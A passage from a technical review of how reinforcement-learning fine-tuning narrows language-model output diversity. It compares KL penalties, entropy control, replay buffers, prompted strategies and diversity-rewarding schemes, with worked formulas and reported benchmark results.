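$$R(y)=R_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

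plus noise. Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If two responses are equally good, their odds under the reference model are now raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, odds of 100 to 1 become 1,000 to 1, and when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, they become 10,000 to 1.

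Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely each response was under two large base models. The more likely response in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with the other.

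This is good evidence that ratings favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that this preference is entirely bias. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more predictable and more helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

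Typicality bias also can't account for most of the narrowing in the one model whose training stages they tested. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3's diversity score on poems fell from 45.4% as a base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. The larger drop came before the model had learned from any preference data, as it did in most of the Olmo comparisons.

A preference reward can also have only a modest effect on diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO with a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts. Embedding-based diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while the variety of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of functionally distinct responses barely changed.

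### How one reward model drowns minority tastes

A preference reward can narrow outputs even if every annotator judges carefully. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier arguments for this. Chakraborty and co-authors argue that a single reward model can't represent people with different preferences, and Xiao and co-authors argue that KL-regularised training amplifies majority preferences.

Suppose 70% of readers prefer a story with a happy ending and 30% prefer the same story with a bleak one. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. A perfectly fitted model would therefore score the happy ending higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. If the reference model writes both endings equally often, the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$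 writes the happy ending $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the bleak one.

| $\beta$ | Happy endings | Bleak endings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The policy matches readers' tastes at $\beta=1$, but at $\beta=0.1$ nearly a third of readers almost never get the ending they prefer. More data doesn't help, because the reward model already fits the average reader perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that the problems caused by typicality bias and by differences between annotators remain as the preference data grows.

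### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something closer to the range it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution.

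On creative writing tasks, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. People also noticed the difference. For each task, 30 annotators rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
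| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the valid answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o. A user who wants variety can therefore start by asking for a list, then ask for probabilities as well if the answers are still too alike. Neither request changes the model's weights, so ordinary prompts will still produce the same narrow range of answers.

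### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty analysed so far is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses. It is high when the policy often generates responses that the reference model would rarely generate. *Forward* KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, and is high when the policy has stopped generating responses that the reference model generates. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", which suggests that forward KL should protect variety.

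Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested this with a model built to write SQL database queries in five styles. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 32 responses per question and identified the style of each from its opening words. The starting model used all five styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, most responses were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

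The optimum under reverse KL doesn't explain this result. If the five styles were equally accurate, that optimum would have kept them all in their original proportions.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook intuition comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either divergence. They derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty as

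$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Two correct answers with the same reward again keep their reference ratio, so forward KL doesn't raise the share of a rare correct answer either.

The two penalties do differ when rewards are unequal. The next table applies both formulas to two responses that start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.95.

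| $\beta$ | Split under reverse KL | Split under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62/38 | 62/38 |
| 0.04 | 78/22 | 74/26 |
| 0.01 | 99.3/0.7 | 91/9 |
| 0.001 | about 100/0 | 99/1 |

Forward KL doesn't guarantee coverage, but it loses much less coverage than reverse KL at small values of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues understate this difference when they conclude that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards.

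Besides using forward rather than reverse KL, Li and colleagues apply the penalty only to prompts that the starting model nearly always solves, which they identify before training by sampling that model several times on each prompt. They compute the penalty on correct responses that the starting model wrote, so it amounts to continued supervised training on the model's own correct answers. This also brings the policy closer to Dymetman's filtered reference model, which forward KL can use as a direct target but reverse KL can't.

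They repeated the comparison on larger tasks and added Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL. The scores below are pass@16 for the two SQL benchmarks and averages of pass@8 to pass@64 for maths. The GRPO column shows results without a KL penalty.

| Model and test | Start | GRPO | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQL training: Bird (same benchmark) | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
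| Same model: Spider (a different SQL benchmark) | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Same model: maths | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths training: maths | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths training: maths | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

On Bird, reverse and forward KL did equally well. Forward KL's advantage was largest on tasks not covered in training, where much of the benefit may come from forgetting less. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so these scores also can't confirm that the five-style result holds for ordinary models.

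A penalty can also estimate one divergence while its gradient follows another. GRPO's usual penalty, $u-\log u-1$, estimates reverse KL, but its gradient for a sampled token is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. Averaged over tokens drawn from the policy, this equals the gradient of *forward* KL at that position. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. The penalty is still computed only on text that the policy writes, whereas Li and colleagues' version uses whole responses from the starting model. That difference may matter more than whether the KL is forward or reverse.

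An early token affects which tokens follow, and so how far the rest of the response departs from the reference model. GRPO's usual KL penalty also ignores this effect, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Their correction adds the later departures to each token's penalty. In their main large-model experiment, it improved pass@16 and kept token entropy higher than the usual penalty did.

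### When any fixed penalty fails

Let $\Delta_R$ be the difference in reward between the best and second-best strategies. Huang and colleagues prove that, under either a KL or a JS penalty, for any probability $p < 1$ there is a finite threshold for $\Delta_R/\beta$ above which the optimal policy gives the best strategy a probability of at least $p$.

JS divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, so the penalty for complete collapse is at most $0.69\beta$. Moving a share $q$ of the probability away from the best strategy lowers expected reward by at least $q\Delta_R$, so the optimum puts at most $0.69\beta/\Delta_R$ of the probability on all other strategies. With $\beta=0.01$ and a reward gap of $\Delta_R=0.05$, that is at most 14%.

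The theorem treats each strategy's reward as fixed, as in the example of the two methods with success rates of 90% and 80%. It doesn't apply when the best strategies tie, and a large enough $\beta$ avoids the threshold. It therefore rules out a fixed penalty that works for every reward gap, but doesn't show that KL penalties are useless.

### Choosing β and a divergence

For preference rewards, a developer can work backwards from the score differences that the reward model can't measure reliably. If a difference of $g$ could be noise, and it should multiply the odds between two responses by no more than $f$, then under reverse KL

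$$\beta\ge\frac{g}{\log f}$$

For $g=0.05$ and $f=2$, this gives a $\beta$ of at least 0.07. In GRPO, $g$ should be the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.2, the minimum rises to 0.36. Such a large penalty will limit how much the reward can improve, but with a smaller one, noise in the reward model will determine which responses the policy keeps producing.

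Judging by the optimum, a large $\beta$ should still allow high accuracy on verifiable rewards. If the reference model is right half the time and the reward is not normalised, the optimum at $\beta=0.22$ is right 99% of the time. In practice, Li and colleagues found that their SQL model learned no better than with *DAPO* once the weight on reverse KL exceeded 0.02, so they used 0.01. That value is defensible as a limit on how far the policy drifts, but it is not a reliable way to keep rare solutions.

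If those solutions matter, Li and colleagues' approach has better support. They recommend a JS divergence penalty on prompts that the starting model solved in all eight attempts. In their SQL experiment, only 692 of 8,958 prompts met this condition, but pass@16 on Bird was 73.5, compared with 67.7 for GRPO without a penalty, and single-answer accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 58.5%. Applying the penalty to every prompt raised pass@16 to 76.6, above the starting model's 75.0, but accuracy fell to 57.4%. The best way to test the penalty is to compare PCMD with and without it at checkpoints with equal accuracy, because a heavy penalty can preserve variety by preventing the model from learning.

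## Keeping rare answers in training: entropy control, replay and prompted strategies

A KL penalty computed on the policy's own rollouts can slow the loss of a rare answer, but it can't reinforce one the policy has stopped sampling. Several other remedies also leave the task reward unchanged. Entropy control changes the updates to keep the policy less sure of the next token. Replay trains on correct responses from earlier in the run or from the starting model. Prompted strategies put a method or an opening in the prompt, so the rollouts include solutions the policy would rarely try unprompted.

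### Why an entropy bonus also feeds mistakes

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small weight $\alpha$ such as 0.01, to the objective. This would work well if the policy chose from a short list of answers. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives all answers equal probability, so the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(R/\alpha)$. All correct answers would be equally likely, and at $\alpha=0.1$ each would be about 22,000 times as likely as any wrong one.

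But there are far more ways to write a wrong response than a right one. If possible wrong responses outnumber right ones by a million to one, that same policy is right only 2% of the time. A smaller $\alpha$ restores accuracy at the optimum, but it also makes the entropy bonus weaker relative to the feedback loop that favours common answers.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. GRPO collapsed sooner with an entropy bonus than without one, and the policy sampled more words irrelevant to a maths solution, such as "cost" and "fine". *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a replay method, reports that an entropy bonus barely changed average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, which was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% with GRPO alone.

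A very small bonus can still help a model find correct answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the highest pass@8 in each of the five ModeBench domains. A weight of 0.001 worked best in two of them, raising pass@8 from 0.49 to 0.64 in Countdown and from 0.46 to 0.49 in MathIR. They ran only two seeds per setting, and pass@8 doesn't show whether the correct answers differed from each other.

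### Uncertain about words, certain about the method

Average token entropy barely changes when a model nearly stops using one of its methods. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and one early token decides between two methods. If the odds at that token go from 50/50 to 99/1, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06, but the average over the whole solution falls by only 0.0006. A slight rise in entropy at other tokens, such as those where the model chooses between "so" and "therefore", would offset that drop.

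Any form of entropy control can therefore keep entropy high and the wording varied while the policy still settles on one method.

### DAPO's higher clipping bound

*DAPO* raises GRPO's upper clipping bound, which limits how much an update can increase a token's probability, from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower bound at 20%. For a token with probability 0.01, the limit rises from 0.012 to 0.0128. Neither upper bound restrains tokens above about 0.83, because even a 20% increase would take their probability past 1.

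The difference accumulates over batches, provided the policy samples the token. If a token with probability 0.01 received a positive advantage in every batch and rose to its limit each time, it would need 22 batches to pass 0.5 under the old bound and 16 under the new one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* that the updates clipped at the upper bound would mostly have raised entropy, while those clipped at the lower bound would mostly have reduced it. Raising only the upper bound therefore lets more entropy-raising updates through.

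Entropy can collapse even without clipping, so clipping is not the root cause. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip, and entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. *DAPO*'s higher clipping bound would have no effect in such a run.

The higher bound also doesn't guarantee varied solutions. *DyJR* used it for every run, including its GRPO baseline, and sampled 16 solutions to each of 50 maths problems. A judge model found only one strategy among the solutions to 88% of the problems after GRPO, compared with 22% for the base model.

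### Covariance and entropy flow

Cui and co-authors (2025) explain entropy loss by a covariance. If training changes the logit of each possible next token $v$ by $\Delta z_v$, then to a first approximation

$$\Delta H=-\,\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

In a simple model with a separate logit for each token, the expected change in token $v$'s logit, $\Delta z_v$, is proportional to $\pi(v)\,(A(v)-\bar A)$, where $A(v)$ is the average advantage of responses that continue with $v$ and $\bar A$ is the average over all continuations. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the policy already favours also lead to better results, and can rise when rarer tokens do better.

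The factor $\pi(v)$ reproduces, at the level of tokens, the feedback loop that favours common answers.

Cui and co-authors proposed two remedies based on this account. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, and Clip-Cov restricts updates on such tokens. Neither method separates harmful losses of entropy from useful ones, since a token may be both likely and well rewarded because it is the only sensible choice.

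Xu and colleagues instead balance the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. Their method, OPEFO, estimates the effect of each sampled token's update. Under their approximation, rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if it is below, while penalising the token has the opposite effect. If $D$ is the total decrease in a batch and $I$ the total increase, OPEFO computes

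$$\lambda=\frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the others by $1-\lambda$. When $D$ is three times $I$, $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and the two totals become equal. Unlike a bonus, this never rewards a token for being unlikely, because the advantage still sets the direction of every update.

The change takes a few lines of code. Xu and colleagues report that it gave the best results on six maths benchmarks with two base models, and kept entropy steadier than a bonus or the higher clipping bound did. They used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ for methods with one update per batch and 10⁻⁶ for methods with eight, so the comparison with clipping isn't exact. The rule is also designed to keep entropy unchanged overall in every batch, even when the policy should become more certain.

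### Protecting plausible rare words

Huang, Xu and colleagues try to protect rare tokens such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning, without protecting noise. Their method, Lp-Reg, discards every candidate next token that is less than 2% as likely as the top one, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If the top token has probability 0.90, the cutoff is 0.018, so the method keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001.

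A forward KL penalty then discourages the policy from dropping the tokens that remain. It applies only where the sampled token passed the filter, was among the least likely 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model), and came from a rollout with a negative advantage. The penalty keeps a few failed solutions from eliminating a useful token.

With Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five maths benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method. A 32-billion-parameter model was also trained with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps without collapsing. These results are good evidence that Lp-Reg stabilises long runs, but weaker evidence that it preserves different solution methods, because a policy can write "wait" and then check the same calculation again. Lp-Reg also doesn't protect useful tokens that fall below its cutoff.

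### Replaying one example of each solution

Entropy control mostly adjusts updates from current rollouts, so it can do little for a solution that has stopped appearing in them. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated how often such a solution comes back. Their toy policy chose among 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that a batch of rollouts contained less than one example of it on average. The group rose back above that level within 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

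Replay removes the need to find the solution again. d'Aliberti and colleagues give each training prompt a buffer. When a rollout reaches a correct mode for the first time, the algorithm stores it, and later examples of that mode change nothing. The buffer holds up to 16 modes. At each update, the algorithm takes the next non-empty buffer in rotation and adds the loss

$$L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal B}\frac{\log\pi(e_c\mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

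where $\mathcal B$ is the set of stored modes for prompt $x$, $e_c$ is the stored example of mode $c$, and $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens. Every mode has the same weight, however often the policy finds it. The replay loss as a whole counts a tenth as much as the only correct rollout in a group of 16.

In a simplified model with $k$ stored modes, replay changes a mode's logit in proportion to $1/k-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the mode's probability. With four stored modes, this difference is +0.249 for a mode with probability 0.001 and −0.45 for one with probability 0.70, so replay raises the rare mode's logit and lowers the common one's. GRPO barely changes the rare mode's logit. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that if the buffer stays fixed, no stored mode's probability can shrink to zero in this model. The proof does not cover modes that the policy never finds.

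Re:Dr adds replay to Dr. GRPO, and Re:Max adds it to MaxRL. MaxRL already gives correct rollouts more weight when they are rare. Each gets an advantage of 7 when two of 16 rollouts are correct, and 1 when eight are. The table shows the effect of replay on each method, averaged over ModeBench domains.

| Model | Re:Dr, pass@8 | Re:Dr, PCMD | Re:Max, pass@8 | Re:Max, PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
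| Falcon3-1B | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Most remedies trade accuracy for variety, so gains in both are unusual. The gains from replay also helped when the task changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers to a problem and then ruled out one option, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have another answer among the eight that still worked.

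### How strong the Re:Max comparison is

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Re:Max and Re:Dr with eight other methods on the smallest model, and both came out ahead on average accuracy and diversity. Relative to Dr. GRPO, Re:Max raised PCMD by 0.32. The closest rival was GAPO, which gives more reward to answers that are rare in their group, at 0.23. SetPO, which rewards a response for adding to the variety of its group, gained 0.07. GAPO was the best of the three on PantryPlan, with a gain of 0.65. The researchers used published settings for these rivals without tuning them for ModeBench, so the ranking could change.

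The Dr. GRPO baseline was also weak. On the Python problems, only 1.5% of its groups contained both right and wrong answers, and every run ended up repeating a single string for each prompt. Much of replay's advantage may therefore have come from rescuing runs that had nearly stopped learning. But Re:Dr still raised PCMD by 0.71 in graph colouring and 0.47 in PantryPlan when compared with baselines tuned for accuracy. Giving the baseline 50% more rollouts, through longer training or larger groups, left its PCMD below 0.02.

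Two further experiments separate the effect of storing a solution from the effect of balancing several. In the first, the buffer held only the first correct answer to each prompt, and average PCMD rose from 0.004 to 0.218, compared with 0.372 for full replay. Even one stored answer can help, perhaps because it often differs from the one that later dominates. In the second, the buffer held every mode but replayed common ones more often. Replaying all modes equally often produced 0.32 more modes per eight attempts, with no clear difference in accuracy.

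Replay doesn't always preserve variety. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, MaxRL's pass@8 on MathIR fell to zero, while Re:Max reached 0.74 with a PCMD of only 0.02. Replay made little difference on PantryPlan. A strong KL penalty did better there on the smallest model because the starting policy was already varied. It reached a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for Re:Dr.

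The method also depends on the checker. Standard maths benchmarks check only the final number, so each buffer holds a single mode. Replay still helped Dr. GRPO there. On AMC23, pass@32 fell from 0.88 before training to 0.77 after Dr. GRPO, but only to 0.85 with replay. MaxRL reached 0.85 without replay, and adding replay did not improve its score. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model on eight Codeforces programming problems, replay raised the share of correct training rollouts by only 1.4 percentage points.

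Replay needs little extra time or memory. On the smallest model, it added 2.4% to the time spent on updates and 1.1% to total running time, and the largest buffer took up less than half a megabyte.

### Replay without mode labels

Li, Galhotra and Cardie's method, TAR, replays solutions from the starting model, but only when training is suppressing them. Before training, the starting model writes 128 responses to each problem. TAR keeps the correct ones and uses an embedding model to choose up to three that are far apart in meaning.

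During training, TAR measures how much less likely each stored solution has become. Let $b$ be the average, over its tokens, of the log-probability under the starting model minus the log-probability under the policy. The weight on replaying that solution is

$$g=\max(1-e^{-b},\,0)$$

The weight is zero if the solution is at least as likely as before, and 0.5 if the geometric mean of its token probabilities has halved. A similar weight on each token focuses the correction on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

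The next table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. "Ungated replay" trains on the same stored solutions all the time.

| | Starting model | GRPO | Ungated replay | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | 36.7% | 37.9% | 37.6% | 41.2% |
| pass@8 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Embedding diversity | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

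TAR recovered a little under half of the diversity that GRPO lost, while ungated replay kept more diversity but learned less. Removing the weight on whole solutions, or replacing it with an on-off switch, left the policy close to where it started, which mostly explains the high diversity in those runs. With a half-billion-parameter model, TAR beat GRPO by only 0.1 points in single-attempt accuracy and 1.5 in pass@8.

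*DyJR* keeps a buffer of recent correct rollouts from the current training run. A correct rollout can enter the buffer at the end of a step and leaves after eight steps. The buffer admits up to 20% of rollouts in the first 20 steps, when the policy narrows fastest, and up to 5% afterwards. A penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence discourages the policy from moving away from the probabilities it assigned to these rollouts when it generated them, but does not maximise those probabilities.

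This penalty can slow a token's decline, but unlike Re:Max's loss, it does little once the token has lost almost all its probability. If $u$ is the token's current probability divided by its old one, the pull on its log-probability has size $u\,|\log(2u/(u+1))|$. That is 0.20 when the token has lost half its probability but only 0.04 when it has lost 99%. The short buffer makes this less serious, since few tokens should fall that far in eight steps.

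With Qwen3-4B-Base, *DyJR* averaged 34.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 29.8% for GRPO and 30.8% for *DAPO*. A judge also counted the strategies tried on 50 problems. The base model tried at least two on 78% of them, compared with 12% after GRPO and 58% after *DyJR*. These counts include strategies that led to wrong answers, so they don't show how many approaches worked.

*DyJR*'s accuracy fell to 30.9% when the buffer kept rollouts for 64 steps, and was 31.7% with a fixed reference. These results seem to count against TAR, which relies on solutions from before training, although TAR replays an old solution only when that solution is losing probability, whereas a fixed reference constantly pulls on the policy. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

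| | Re:Max | TAR | *DyJR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | One correct rollout per mode | Up to three correct solutions per problem from the starting model | Correct rollouts from the last eight steps |
| How it separates solutions | The checker's mode label | An embedding model | It doesn't |
| When replay acts | At every update once a buffer has an example | When a stored solution loses probability | At every step once the buffer holds 512 rollouts |
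| Main extra work | Scoring up to 16 examples per update | 128 samples per problem before training | 512 replayed rollouts for every 4,096 new ones |

### Suggesting a strategy in the prompt

Replay can preserve only answers that a model has already written. Mesh Learning, which Huang and colleagues based on their theory of competing strategies, gets ideas for solving each problem from a stronger model. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of different methods for each problem, without calculations or answers. The policy then writes a separate set of rollouts for each description, considering whether the suggested method applies before solving the problem. At test time, the policy receives no suggestions and proposes its own strategy.

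A second part stops one strategy from outgrowing the others. For each strategy $i$, let $d_i$ be the average log-probability of its correct rollouts under the policy minus the average under the starting model. With $m$ strategies, the balancing term lowers the objective by a small multiple of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\text{softmax}(d_1,\dots,d_m)\big)$$

If four strategies have grown by 2, 1, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The term lowers the first, which is above one quarter, and raises the other three, the last most strongly. If all four grow by the same amount, the term has no effect, so it doesn't hold back general improvement.

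Mesh Learning had the highest accuracy in all eight combinations of two Qwen models and four benchmarks. Its largest gain was on the 2026 AIME maths competition, where it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best other method. This 13.4-point gain is equivalent to solving four more of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, a much larger test, the gain for the same model was 2.5 points. With 128 attempts per problem, the model scored 32.6 points higher on the 2026 AIME than with the other methods, which suggests that the policy had kept a wider range of useful approaches.

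The suggestions alone did little to improve scores. GRPO scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME with or without them, and DAPO dropped from 40.8% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME with them. GSPO did improve on MATH-500, from 79.8% to 85.3%. The balancing term therefore seems to matter most. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of correct methods per problem in these comparisons, so the evidence that balanced training leads to varied solutions is still indirect.

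### Asking for a second method

*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) prompts the policy for alternative solutions to a problem only once the policy can solve it. This makes good use of problems that no longer give GRPO much training signal. When enough of a problem's eight rollouts are correct, the algorithm takes one of median length, presents it as "Method 1" and prompts the policy for a genuinely different second method.

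An alternative solution is accepted only if it reaches the right answer and a 9-billion-parameter judge model rates its reasoning as sound. The judge also scores its similarity to the first method from 0 to 100, and the score must be below 95. This limit is lenient, but the algorithm then picks the least similar solution that qualifies. The policy trains on this solution together with its own shortest correct one, which helps it retain the original approach.

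The results are mixed. Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 hard problems and tested it on 400 from Omni-MATH, a harder collection. When they introduced the method after 5,000 steps of GRPO, pass@16 peaked at 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. But the score fluctuated between checkpoints, so comparing peaks may exaggerate the gain. When they used the method from the start, single-attempt accuracy after 6,000 steps was lower than with GRPO, at 14.4% versus 20.5% on Omni-MATH and 55.5% versus 69.7% on MATH.

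Much of the extra variety was in wrong solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the methods used in the responses. On MATH, it counted 0.84 more methods per problem than with GRPO across all responses, but only 0.25 more among correct ones. On Omni-MATH, with the delayed version, the differences were 0.65 and 0.10.

### Openings from a weaker model

The helper does not have to be stronger than the policy. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-1B or Gemma-2-2B begin a solution and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finish it. The small model's text is unfamiliar to the larger model, which raises the entropy of the larger model's predictions. This effect fades after a few steps of reasoning, so the researchers cut each opening just before the larger model's entropy dropped most sharply. They used openings for 20% of the training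 prompts and the plain question for the rest.

The trained models outperformed GRPO in most tests, and the gain in pass@k grew with $k$. With the openings, fewer groups were entirely right or entirely wrong, which gave GRPO more training signal. But average reward during training was lower, and token entropy eventually fell to about the same level as in ordinary GRPO. The openings seem to delay narrowing and have some lasting benefit. They aren't labelled by method, so training can't balance one approach against another.

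### Choosing a remedy

If the checker can identify the mode of each correct answer, replaying one example per mode is the best-supported choice, because it acts directly on the variety the developer wants to keep. This suits planning problems, puzzles and code whose behaviour a test can classify. For ordinary maths, a developer could use a judge model to label methods, but d'Aliberti and colleagues haven't tested that, and labelling errors would change which solutions count as different.

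When the checker only marks answers right or wrong, TAR and *DyJR* are easier to use. TAR makes more sense if the starting model already produces varied solutions and the aim is to keep them. *DyJR* needs neither labels nor a large set of samples before training, but it can lose a method that goes unused for more than eight steps.

Prompted strategies justify using a helper model when the policy rarely samples the alternatives on its own. Mesh Learning has the stronger accuracy results, while *ROAM-GRPO* better suits users who will check many attempts and can accept a lower success rate for each.

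Entropy control is the easiest place to start. *DAPO*'s higher bound requires changing only one setting and applies to runs that take several updates per batch, while OPEFO can be used for runs that take one. Either can be combined with replay. Both can keep entropy up without keeping a second solution, so they should be judged by PCMD at matched accuracy.

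## Rewarding answers that differ from the rest of the group

Some remedies change the reward, or the advantage computed from it, so that rare or different answers earn more. Entropy control and replay don't change the task reward, so a rollout that uses an unusual method still earns no more than one that uses the standard method. A developer who changes the reward or advantage this way has to decide what counts as different and how to combine the bonus with the quality score.

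Suppose a group has eight rollouts. Six are correct and share a method, one is correct but uses another method, and one is wrong. Plain GRPO gives each of the seven correct rollouts an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Six rollouts reinforce the common method and one reinforces the other, so the common method gains six times as much.

### Counting repeats

The most direct correction is to divide each reward by how common its answer is. Sinha and colleagues call this inverse probability scaling. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, replaces the reward $r(o)$ of an outcome $o$ with

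$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\,\epsilon)}$$

where $\hat p(o)$ is the share of the group that reached $o$ and $\epsilon$ prevents extreme values. The rest of the GRPO update stays the same.

If each method counts as an outcome, the six common solutions now earn $1/0.75=1.33$ each, the other correct solution earns 8, and the wrong one earns 0. The rewards for each correct method add up to 8, however many rollouts used it. After normalisation, the advantages are −0.29 for each common solution, +2.60 for the other correct one and −0.87 for the wrong one, so the update pushes down the common method's probability even though the method is correct. If the policy's probabilities match the shares in the group, the wrong answer becomes slightly more likely, because its logit falls by less than the probability-weighted average fall across the three outcomes.

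Sinha and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, training leaves a policy unchanged if its outcome probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Under a right-or-wrong reward, such a policy splits its probability equally among the correct outcomes. Graded rewards are riskier. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have 0.1 each, a proportional policy gives the excellent answer only 9% of the time.

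Scaling rewards by group counts also corrects only part of the imbalance between common and rare answers. In groups of 16, an answer with probability 0.30 appears in almost every group, while one with probability 0.003 appears in about 5% of them. On average, the common answer still receives about 21 times as much reward as the rare one, compared with 100 times without scaling.

On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, IPS-GRPO cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The researchers also report less collapse, with equal or better performance, in language-model reasoning and molecule design.

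Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, use counts more gently. Their method, GAPO, is for prompts with a known list of $L$ valid answers. If $f$ is an answer's share of the valid responses in the group, its reward is

$$1-\Big(f-\frac1L\Big)$$

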